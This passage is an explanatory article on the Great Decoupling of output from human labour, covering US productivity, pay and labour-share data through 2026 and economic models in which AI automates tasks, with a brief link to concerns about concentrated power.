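# The Great Decoupling of economic output from human labour, and its link to the concentration of power through AI

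## What the Great Decoupling means

The Great Decoupling is a name for a gap in US economic data. From the 1980s the income of typical households grew more slowly than productivity, and from about 2000 job growth fell behind as well. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who were then studying the economics of technology at the MIT Sloan School of Management, made the phrase known between 2012 and 2015. In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence it has since taken on a stronger sense, a state in which output grows without needing more human labour, or any. (Writers on trade also speak of decoupling when they mean the loosening of economic ties between the United States and China, the subject of *Trump actually started to decouple America from China* and a separate matter.)

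The stronger sense interests people who worry about power as well as those who worry about wages. Most adults have some leverage over employers and governments because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. If AI systems did the work, that leverage might weaken at the same time as a few companies and states gained control of the systems. The feared result is power concentration, in which a small group makes the important decisions with few effective checks. Several separate steps lie between disappointing wage growth and that outcome, and using one phrase for all of them makes it easy to overlook some.

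### The original claim

Brynjolfsson and McAfee set out their thesis most fully in *The Great Decoupling*, an interview with the *Harvard Business Review* editors Bernstein and Raman (2015). They followed four measures of the US economy: GDP per person (the value of what the country produces in a year, divided by its population), labour productivity (output per hour worked), the number of jobs, and median household income (the level that half of households are above and half below). For more than three decades after the Second World War, all four rose almost in lockstep.

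GDP per person and productivity then kept climbing, while growth in income and jobs weakened at different times. Median income growth began to falter in the 1980s and turned negative in the fifteen years before the interview. The median household earned less in 2015 than in 1998, after adjustment for inflation and household size. Private-sector job growth weakened later and stayed weak throughout the 2000s, even while the economy was expanding. McAfee (2012), in *The Great Decoupling of the US Economy*, had dated the two changes more precisely, to the early 1980s for income and the years after 2001 for jobs. According to McAfee, the economy still created plenty of jobs between those dates, but they were low-paying, and afterwards it did not create enough even of these. The Great Decoupling therefore refers to two changes about twenty years apart, and an explanation for one may not explain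 the other.

They attributed the decoupling mainly to digital technology. Payroll and stock-control software took over routine office work, and automated machinery took over routine factory work. People in the middle of the pay scale had done much of this work. Meanwhile, data analysis and fast communications made people with engineering, creative and design skills more valuable. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. McAfee added in 2012 that as computers and robots got cheaper, rational employers would increasingly buy technology instead of hiring people. Brynjolfsson also pointed out that digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, so one product can serve a whole market and its makers can collect most of the gains.

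They blamed technology, rather than tax policy or weak unions, because the trend crossed borders. Germany, Sweden and the United States treat workers quite differently, yet the middle class had shrunk in all three, which suggested a common cause. This argument is reasonable but a bit thin. For Sweden, Finland and Germany, Brynjolfsson cited growing income inequality, a looser finding than four lines diverging on a chart. Trade also affects many countries, and Brynjolfsson himself quoted an estimate that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment. Some labour economists doubted the diagnosis from the start, including David Autor of MIT, who saw "not a lot of evidence it's linked to computers" when interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013).

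### Pay, productivity and the labour share

McAfee also told the *Harvard Business Review* editors that the portion of GDP going to workers had held steady for decades and then dropped sharply after 2000. This is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. Capital means the lasting things people own and use to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share by dividing workers' total compensation, including benefits, by output over the same period.

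That definition ties pay to productivity by arithmetic alone:

labour share = (average hourly wage × hours worked) ÷ output

Output divided by hours worked is labour productivity, so the same equation reads:

labour share = average hourly wage ÷ labour productivity

If the average wage and productivity grow at the same rate, labour's share of output stays the same. If productivity grows faster, the share falls, and the wider the gap, the larger the fall. Suppose an hour of work yields $100 of output, of which the worker gets $60. Productivity then rises by 50%, to $150, and pay by 20%, to $72. The worker earns $12 more an hour, while the amount going to the owners of capital rises from $40 to $78. The labour share is now 72 ÷ 150, or 48%, down from 60%. That is a fall of one fifth, because 1.2 ÷ 1.5 is 0.8. For small changes over a single year, subtracting the growth rates gives a close estimate: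 productivity growth of 2% and wage growth of 1% shrink the share by about 1%, from 60% to 59.4%.

The identity holds only for average pay including benefits, and only if the same price index is used to adjust pay and output for inflation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee charted median household income, which can stagnate while the labour share stays constant if pay at the top grows fast enough to pull up the average, because the share counts a chief executive's salary together with a cleaner's. Pessoa and Van Reenen (2012), in *Decoupling of Wage Growth and Productivity Growth*, gave the two gaps separate names. "Net decoupling" is the gap between growth in productivity and growth in average compensation, and it can happen only if the labour share falls. "Gross decoupling" is the gap between growth in productivity and growth in the median wage, adjusted for consumer prices. It also includes the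 effects of inequality between workers, benefits that employers pay on top of wages, and any divergence between consumer prices and the prices of what the economy produces. They found that in Britain, productivity outgrew the median wage by about 42% between 1972 and 2010, with almost no net decoupling. How the American gap divides up is still in dispute.

To explain why wages would lag, economists look at the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work. In a competitive market it sets the wage, because employers gain from hiring as long as another hour brings in more than it costs, and competition between them bids pay up towards the value of that extra output. Labour productivity is the average output over all hours worked, and it can rise without the marginal product rising. Suppose one attendant in a warehouse minds machines that ship 1,000 parcels an hour.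 Output per hour worked is 1,000 parcels, but a second attendant might add only five. Faster machines would raise the average but not attendants' pay, unless they also raised what one more attendant could add.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. It is the percentage by which they increase capital per hour of labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model with these two inputs, more capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, more capital raises the labour share, because the new machines still need workers, who are now relatively scarce. McAfee cited a study in which Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the labour share had fallen in 42 of 59 countries. They attributed the fall to cheaper equipment, which had led firms to replace workers with capital.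 That explanation requires an elasticity above 1.

### The stronger sense

By 2012, Brynjolfsson and McAfee had also raised the possibility of an economy that "just might not need a great deal of human labor", urging readers to prepare for it at the end of *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor. This differs from the lagging median income on their chart because it concerns how much labour production requires, rather than who receives the output.

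Recent writers often mean the latter. Visser (2026), in *When Growth Detaches from Labor*, heads a note to investors with "The Great Decoupling" and describes a possible future in which output scales with compute and no longer with the number of people employed. Compute means the chips, and the running time on them, that companies use to train and run AI systems. It is an unusual kind of capital because the capacity it provides, which Edhan and Hellman (2026) call "artificial labour" in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, does tasks that would otherwise require a worker. Investors can still build more of it, own it and collect its earnings, as they can with a machine.

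The economist Pascual Restrepo formalises the stronger sense in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the economically valuable work that people do, and treats it as a method for turning compute into work. AGI makes it feasible to replace any worker, but whether that is worth doing depends on how much compute the job would use and what else that compute could produce. If compute then grows without limit, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, regardless of how many people work.

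Wages stay above zero in this model because human work still saves some compute, but they cannot exceed the cost of doing the same work by machine. The labour share heads towards zero because it is total wages divided by output, and output keeps growing. If workers together earn $60 out of an output of $100, and still earn $60 when output reaches $6,000, their share falls from 60% to 1%.

The stronger sense also comes in degrees, which people who use it do not always distinguish. Output might grow while total human hours stay flat, with people still indispensable for part of the work. Or output might continue much as before even if everyone stopped working. Restrepo describes something close to the second case, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of today's workforce stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

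### Three claims that often travel together

Much writing on the subject conflates three claims. The first, that pay has lagged behind productivity, is a matter of measurement. The second, that output will stop depending on human labour, is a prediction. The third, that rulers and owners will then no longer need the population, is a political argument.

The political argument has several versions. In an early one, Edge's *Death Is Optional*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that the twentieth century was an age of mass politics because every person had value as a soldier and factory worker, and that most people may lose that value in the twenty-first. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future with AGI to resource-rich states, which can neglect their citizens because their wealth does not come from taxing people's work. *Gradual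 Disempowerment* (2025) focuses on consumers. It argues that markets serve human wants because people have money to spend, and that most people have money because they can do useful work. If that work is replaced, the money by default goes elsewhere. Brynjolfsson also later wrote about automation and lost bargaining power.

A gap between pay and productivity does not prove that output can be produced without labour. In the worked example above, the labour share fell by a fifth, but every hour of work remained as necessary as before. Pessoa and Van Reenen list causes that would open such a gap without any change in technology, such as weaker competition, which lets firms charge more over cost, or, in some models, weaker bargaining by workers. Employers also still spend heavily on labour. Fortune (2026) put the US labour share at 52.8% in the second quarter of the year, which is the lowest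 since records began in 1947 but still more than half of income. Firms would be unlikely to spend that much on workers if they could produce the same output without them.

The prediction about AGI also doesn't depend on the historical claim. If an economist showed that the whole historical gap was an artefact of price indexes, that would refute Brynjolfsson and McAfee's reading of the past but not the prediction, which rests on what future machines can do and what they cost to run.

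Nor would people who were no longer needed for production automatically lose political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies still pay them pensions, partly because they vote. A population not needed for production might still own shares in the machines or hold enforceable rights. In Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to the owners of compute, but the model leaves open who they are. They could be a handful of firms or, as Restrepo suggests, the public, if governments treated compute like land or another natural resource and spread the returns. Rulers also need people for more than production. Harari's soldier and factory worker were often the same person, but people could become unnecessary to armies and economies at quite different times, so a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might still need some of them as soldiers.

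## What the figures on productivity, pay and labour's share show

Economists using the same official US statistics have reached very different estimates of how far pay has fallen behind productivity. In 2015 Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that productivity rose by about 72% between 1973 and 2014, while the median worker's hourly pay, including benefits, rose by about 9%. In 2008 the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein had found that productivity doubled between 1970 and 2006 and that pay grew at roughly the same rate. The results differ because the economists compared different kinds of pay and corrected for inflation in different ways.

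### One economy, five gaps

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose output per hour rises by 60% over thirty years, and a statistician compares this rise with pay in five ways.

| Measure of pay | Growth in pay | Growth in output per hour | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, consumer prices | 15% | 60% | 45 |
| Median wage plus benefits, consumer prices | 22% | 60% | 38 |
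| Average wage plus benefits, consumer prices | 38% | 60% | 22 |
| Average wage plus benefits, output prices | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| Average wage plus benefits, output prices, with depreciation taken off output | 52% | 54% | 2 |

Adding benefits to pay narrows the gap if employers spend a growing share of their staff costs on health insurance and pensions. Average pay, unlike median pay, reflects the salaries of the best paid, which grew fastest in this economy. The choice of price index matters because households spend a lot on things like rent, while the economy also produces machinery and computers, whose prices tend to rise more slowly or fall. A worker's pay can therefore keep up with the prices of what firms sell but still fall behind the cost of living. Depreciation is the value that equipment loses as it wears out or goes out of date. Some output only replaces that lost value, so it isn't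 available for wages or profit.

The top row measures gross decoupling in Pessoa and Van Reenen's sense, and the last two rows measure net decoupling. Bivens and Mishel traced more than two-thirds of the gap they measured in the United States to inequality, meaning both the widening spread of pay and labour's shrinking share. The rest came from the difference between price indexes. In *AI could make us more productive*, Letzing calls the gap "yawning" in comparisons that leave out supervisors.

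Productivity growth can still raise pay even when the gap between productivity and pay is wide. In 2017 Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that, in the United States since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median and average compensation. They interpreted this as evidence that productivity was still raising pay while something else held median pay down.

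The labour share also has measurement problems. A shopkeeper's income is partly a wage and partly a return on the shop, and no record separates the two. To estimate the wage part, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. In 2013 Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that about a third of the fall in the official US share came from how this income is treated.

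Labour's share also depends on what the measure covers. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department data on gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau's figure for the same quarter, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, is still above half.

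Even hours worked are uncertain. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles) reports that Britain's household survey records more hours than newer methods do, and that productivity has therefore grown faster than statisticians first thought. On the new official method, British output was 7.9% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in 2019, and hours were 0.9% lower. Output therefore seems to have grown without more work, but the fall in hours is so small that a slightly higher count could turn it into a rise.

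### The dispute over the employment gap

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also charted productivity against the number of jobs, and the two lines separated at the end of the 1990s. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines*, a reply to their New York Times article, instead placed the break around 1980, too early for the digital technology of the 2000s to have caused it.

The earlier date comes from using a different measure. According to the reply, labour productivity is a poor gauge of technology because it rises whenever firms give workers more equipment or hire more skilled people. The alternative is total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. If capital and the workforce each grow by 2% and output grows by 3%, total factor productivity grows by 1%. By this measure the gap reversed, with employment keeping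 pace with productivity for about three decades after 1947 and then growing faster. The Breakthrough Institute attributed the change to a long shift in the kind of work people do. Manufacturing's share of private non-farm jobs fell from about 40% in 1947 to 11% in 2010, while services' share rose from 16% to more than 52%.

So the break that the reply found around 1980 is when employment began to pull ahead of productivity, not an older start to the same gap. The change of measure is also open to objection. When a firm replaces clerks with software, its remaining staff have more capital to work with, and total factor productivity deducts the effect of that extra capital. This removes part of what Brynjolfsson and McAfee were trying to detect. A deeper problem with both charts is that the number of jobs depends largely on how many people are of working age, and there is no particular reason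 why it should grow at the same rate as any kind of productivity.

### Why labour's share fell

McAfee cited Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation that labour's share fell because equipment became cheaper. In their 2014 study, they found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell from about 64% in 1975 to 59% in 2012, and that it tended to fall further in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. From this pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, and attributed roughly half of the fall in labour's share to cheaper investment goods.

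This explanation works only if the elasticity is above 1, and economists have not settled whether it is. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites earlier estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 and gives its own estimate of 0.92 for the United States.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin favoured trade as the explanation for the fall in labour's share of income in the United States. American firms moved the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad, and labour's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. They calculated that growing exposure could account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall over 25 years. But if trade were the only cause, labour's share should have risen in the countries that took over the work, and Karabarbounis and Neiman found that it fell in China too.

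Market concentration is another possible explanation for the fall in labour's share. In 2020 David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen found that sales had shifted towards very large "superstar" firms, which spend relatively little of their revenue on labour. The overall share could therefore fall even if a typical firm spent as much of its revenue on staff as before. Simcha Barkai, also in 2020, estimated that the share of income American companies needed to pay for their capital had fallen too, while the share going to profit beyond that normal cost had grown. This counts against the idea that machines simply replaced workers, since spending on capital should then have taken up more of income.

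Stansbury and Summers blamed the fall in labour's share on weaker unions and a decline in workers' bargaining power generally. They estimated that the total extra pay people earn from belonging to a union or working for a large or very profitable employer fell from about 12% of the net output of US non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. This drop is about as large as the whole fall in labour's share on many measures.

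In 2022, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the main study on automation. They attributed between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to the falling relative pay of people who did routine work in industries that were automating quickly. Their estimate measures changes in pay between groups of workers, and relates only indirectly to labour's share. One of their measures of automation was the fall in an industry's labour share, so the study is not independent evidence that automation caused that fall.

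Added together, these estimates would account for far more than the whole fall in labour's share. This is partly because they cover different periods and define the share differently, and partly because the causes overlap. Cheap computing helps a large retailer grow and makes a supply chain in Asia easier to run, and a firm that can move production abroad has more bargaining power with its union. A researcher who tests one cause at a time will probably attribute to it some of the effect of the others.

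### How wages can rise while the share falls

Autor and Kausik are more optimistic than most about how a falling labour share affects wages. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour, and automation can lower labour's share while raising output per hour. Suppose workers receive 60% of the $100 they produce each hour, and new machinery cuts their share to 57%. Their wage still rises if output per hour exceeds about $105.30. If output reaches $110, their hourly wage rises from $60 to $62.70, but if it reaches only $103, their wage falls to about $58.70.

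Autor and Kausik treated labour's share as an adjustable measure of how much production depends on people rather than machines, and held capital per hour worked fixed. They assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Lowering labour's share gives workers a smaller fraction of output, but it may also raise output. The wage peaks where cutting the share by another 1% would raise output per hour by exactly 1%. They proved that the share at which this happens depends only on capital per hour worked. In the simplest case, the more capital per hour an economy has, the lower that share is. An economy with few machines gains little by relying on them more, while one with many wastes them if people keep doing work the machines could do.

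To find which side of the peak real economies are on, they fitted a standard production function to US data from 1954 to 2019 and to data from Japan, Britain and nine EU countries, starting in 1995. In all twelve countries, they estimated that labour's share was above the level at which the average wage peaks, so a fall in the share would raise the wage. The estimated effect was smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. For the United States, a fall of 1% in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, went with a wage increase of 2.4%, which requires output per hour to rise by about 3.4%.

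In their series, the US labour share fell by about 0.1% a year. Multiplied by 2.4, that decline added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual wage growth, or about 16% of all real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Better technology and more capital per worker explained most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which by the same reasoning slowed wage growth by about 6%.

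Autor and Kausik acknowledge that their result depends on the share having fallen because of new technology or more capital. If firms instead used market power to keep more of the income, wages would fall with no gain in output to offset the loss. One of the studies they cite for that possibility is Autor's work on superstar firms. Their result also concerns the average wage, so it is compatible with pay cuts in some sectors and greater inequality.

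There is a less visible assumption behind the numbers: total factor productivity stays fixed while the labour share changes. With an elasticity of exactly 1, their formula for the percentage change in the wage when the share rises by 1% reduces to:

1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour worked)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A share of 62% and capital of $180 per hour worked give 1 − 0.62 × 5.19, or about −2.2, which is close to their US result. But the logarithm depends on the unit. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, the formula gives 1 − 0.62 × (−1.71), or about +2.1, and a falling share would reduce wages. Holding productivity fixed means assuming something different in each unit, and the choice of dollars is only a convention. The 16% figure and the verdict on the twelve countries look fragile because they depend on that choice. The basic point that wages can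 rise while labour's share falls still holds.

### The record in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, a record low. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, the fastest since 2020, while total hours worked did not rise. One quarter is weak evidence, and the Bureau had first estimated that growth at 3.6%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, where industrial robots are most common, it has grown by only 0.3% a year.

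*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and restraint in hiring after companies took on too many people following the pandemic. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter, and Daco does not see 50% as a floor for labour's share. The share was falling long before chatbots existed, which supports his account of the past. His account is a weaker guide to the latest figures, because he was speaking in early September, before the quarter with 4.9% growth had ended.

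Whether American workers got a real pay rise over the past year depends on whether benefits count as pay, one of the choices in the table above. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter, or 0.7% after inflation. Average hourly earnings, which exclude benefits, rose by 3.1% in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That would be a small real loss at the inflation rate of about 3.5% implied by the two compensation figures.

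Jobs have held up better than pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* shows modest growth for a country with more than 160 million people in work. The Associated Press' *US hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that small loss and revisions that removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. The Bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000, so the November figure is indistinguishable from no change. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Unemployment is 4%.

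The breakdown by industry does not look like widespread replacement of workers by AI either. Professional and business services, which include much of the office work that AI systems can do, had gained 269,000 jobs by October from a low point a year earlier. The information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, lost about 33,000 between August and October. AI may have caused some of those losses, but the sector is small and the payroll figures do not record why jobs disappeared.

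### Krugman's argument about data centres

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI can hurt workers without doing any of their work, because data centres cost so much. When an economy is close to full employment, a surge of borrowing by technology companies pushes up interest rates, and other firms put off projects. Economists call this crowding out and usually blame government deficits for it. Krugman says AI companies are fairly insensitive to interest rates because their chips lose value so quickly that borrowing costs matter less than they would for a building. Since the start of 2023, investment in information technology has risen as a share of GDP while all other investment has fallen. Nothing similar happened in the technology boom of the 1990s. Krugman attributes this to foreign investors, who supplied much of the money then, and sees no sign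 of such an inflow now.

*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) estimates how investment in AI affects employment. A large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, once running, employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Krugman applies this ratio to a forecast that the largest technology companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres by 2032, and estimates that this investment will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than the same capital would otherwise. He doesn't expect unemployment to rise by ten million, because people who compete for fewer openings accept lower pay. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) predicts slower wage growth and, conceivably, falling real wages.

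The direction of the argument is plausible, but ten million is probably too high. In the national accounts, fixed assets include houses and roads. Krugman thinks data centres displace housing, among other things, and a finished house employs almost nobody, so taking a dollar from housing eliminates far fewer permanent jobs than taking a dollar from a factory. Interest rates have also been high for other reasons, including inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so some of the lost investment might have disappeared without AI. The effect on manual jobs may even be positive while construction lasts. The Associated Press credits AI investment with lifting blue-collar hiring, and factories and construction firms added a combined 21,000 jobs in November.

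### Separating AI from other causes

If Krugman is right, AI could lower labour's share before it replaces any workers. Labour's share could also fall because technology companies gained market power, or because AI took over people's tasks. The national share would fall in all three cases, so to tell them apart, economists need to compare people whose work AI can do with people whose work it cannot.

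Two studies from 2025 did this, with different results. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. The two results are compatible if firms stopped hiring beginners but kept their existing staff. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit young programmers at about the same time, and the ADP study could only partly correct for that. Both studies cover a period when people used much weaker systems than those of late 2026, which can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

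The national accounts would give poor early warning if output were to stop depending on human labour, because they record what firms paid people last quarter. A firm will go on paying a worker until a machine can do the same job for less, and before that its accounts may look much as they always have. Labour's share could stay near half of income while the cost of machine work fell steadily towards the wage, and then drop quickly once machines became as cheap as workers.

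## Economic models in which output grows without human labour

The Great Decoupling, in its stronger sense, is the limiting case of growth formulas that economists have used since the 1960s. Whether a real economy would approach that limit depends on how well machines can replace people. Economists used to represent this with a single number for the whole economy. More recently, they have divided work into tasks and asked which ones machines can do, and at what cost.

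### Capital and labour in one formula

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce with given amounts of its inputs. The standard one for capital and labour is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production. The constant r, at most 1, sets how easily capital can replace labour, because the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − r). The elasticity is 2 when r is 0.5, close to 1 when r is close to 0, and below 1 when r is negative.

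In a competitive market, both the wage and labour's share then depend only on output per worker:

wage = (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1 − r)

labour share = (1 − a) ÷ (Y/L)^r

Suppose a is 0.4, r is 0.5 and each worker starts with one unit of capital. Output per worker is then 1, the wage is 0.6 and labour's share of output is 60%. If capital grows to 100 units per worker, output per worker becomes (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or about 21, where 10 is the square root of 100. The wage rises to 0.6 × 4.6, or 2.76, so workers can buy 4.6 times as much as before, but labour's share falls to 0.6 ÷ 4.6, or 13%.

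The same hundredfold rise in capital has very different effects at other elasticities:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | unchanged | 1.5% |

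At an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker cannot exceed about 1.67, however much capital people accumulate, and nearly all income goes to workers. If machines are perfect substitutes, output keeps growing in step with capital, but an extra worker adds no more to output than before. The wage gain is largest at an elasticity a little above 1, so workers who cared only about their pay would want machines to be a fairly good but not very good substitute for them.

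Extra capital does not lower the wage in any of these cases, but it can once there is a third input. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital alongside ordinary machines and buildings. In this model, more AI reduces wages only if it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. The wage falls in that case because workers and AI share the same ordinary capital. For instance, if ordinary capital is fixed in quantity and always earns a third of income, more AI lowers the wage only when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 3, although it lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity exceeds 1.

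Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a survey of earlier studies that supports a mean of 0.3, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Autor and Kausik estimated 0.72 for the countries in their data other than the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is an exception. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US private business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. The price of computing power fell faster than businesses increased their use of it, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

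In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell accepts this account of the past but expects AI to end the pattern. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, they lose value and hands gain it. Robots that could do everything hands do would stay useful however many there were. Estimates from the past can't rule this out, because they describe machines that needed people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that the elasticity may not be stable. A formula with two inputs can represent the arrival of such robots only as an unexplained jump in r, which is a good reason to look at tasks instead.

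### Automating one task at a time

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks, such as adding up numbers or recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by the compute a machine needs to do the task. The automation index is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. Capital or labour can do any task up to that level, but only labour can do harder ones. The index rises exponentially, much as computing power has done, and the share of tasks below it rises too.

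In Korinek and Suh's model, capital is a perfect substitute for labour within an automated task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A restaurant, for example, can't make up for having no cooks by taking bookings more efficiently. The same machine can therefore raise the value of some work while destroying the value of other work.

With an elasticity between tasks of 0.5, one of the values they use, and overall productivity set to 1, their equations for output and the wage become:

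Y = 1 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

wage = [Y × (1 − Φ)/L]²

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and a unit of capital is as much machinery as does one worker's job. With one unit of labour and ten of capital, they give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
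| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises at first because automation puts plentiful capital to work and lets people concentrate on the tasks that limit total output. Each further step also pushes workers into fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. Past about 70% in this example, the second effect is stronger. Labour's share falls throughout, even while the wage more than quadruples.

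Labour stops being scarce when each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, that is, when L/(1 − Φ) equals K/Φ. Rearranging gives the threshold:

Φ = (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Above it, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only humans can do, so some work alongside machines on automated tasks. A worker then earns exactly as much as one unit of capital, even though machines still cannot do every task, and output is proportional to K + L. The elasticity does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how far wages fall. With an elasticity of 0.2 and the same inputs, Korinek and Suh find that wages drop by about 85% once machines can do more than about 83% of tasks.

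Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the larger capital stock raises the threshold and makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. The long-run outcome depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of human work, which they think plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is, machines eventually reach it, and wages then fall to the value of the capital that could replace a worker, however much people save.

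If some tasks always remain out of reach, wages can rise for ever, provided that the remaining tasks do not disappear too quickly. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse. If they take over less than 9%, wages grow as fast as output and labour keeps a stable share of it. Between those rates, wages keep growing but output outruns them. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so pay rises without limit while labour's share tends to zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition has the share tending to one in this range, but the growth rates they give imply zero.)

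They also simulated four paths:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If there is a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

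These are illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. The 18% growth rate, for example, depends on the assumption that a unit of capital can produce half its own value every year without workers.

Scarce materials worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even on the slow path, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation always outpaces capital accumulation. Automating research has the opposite effect on wages, because new technology raises the returns to both labour and capital. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so it is unresolved which is stronger.

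Jones and Tonetti find a starker version of the result about tasks that machines can never do, because in their model machines also keep improving at the tasks they already do. If people must always do 5% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do every task by some date, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. In a calibration that continues historical patterns, the growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so if the model is right, decades of growth figures could be consistent with either outcome.

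Their model also suggests that automating a large part of the economy may raise output surprisingly little. If AI did all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, because everything else would still take as much work as before. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

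### Restrepo's economy of compute

Korinek and Suh treat full automation as one scenario among several, whereas Restrepo takes AGI as his premise. In his model, the amount of work done on any task is:

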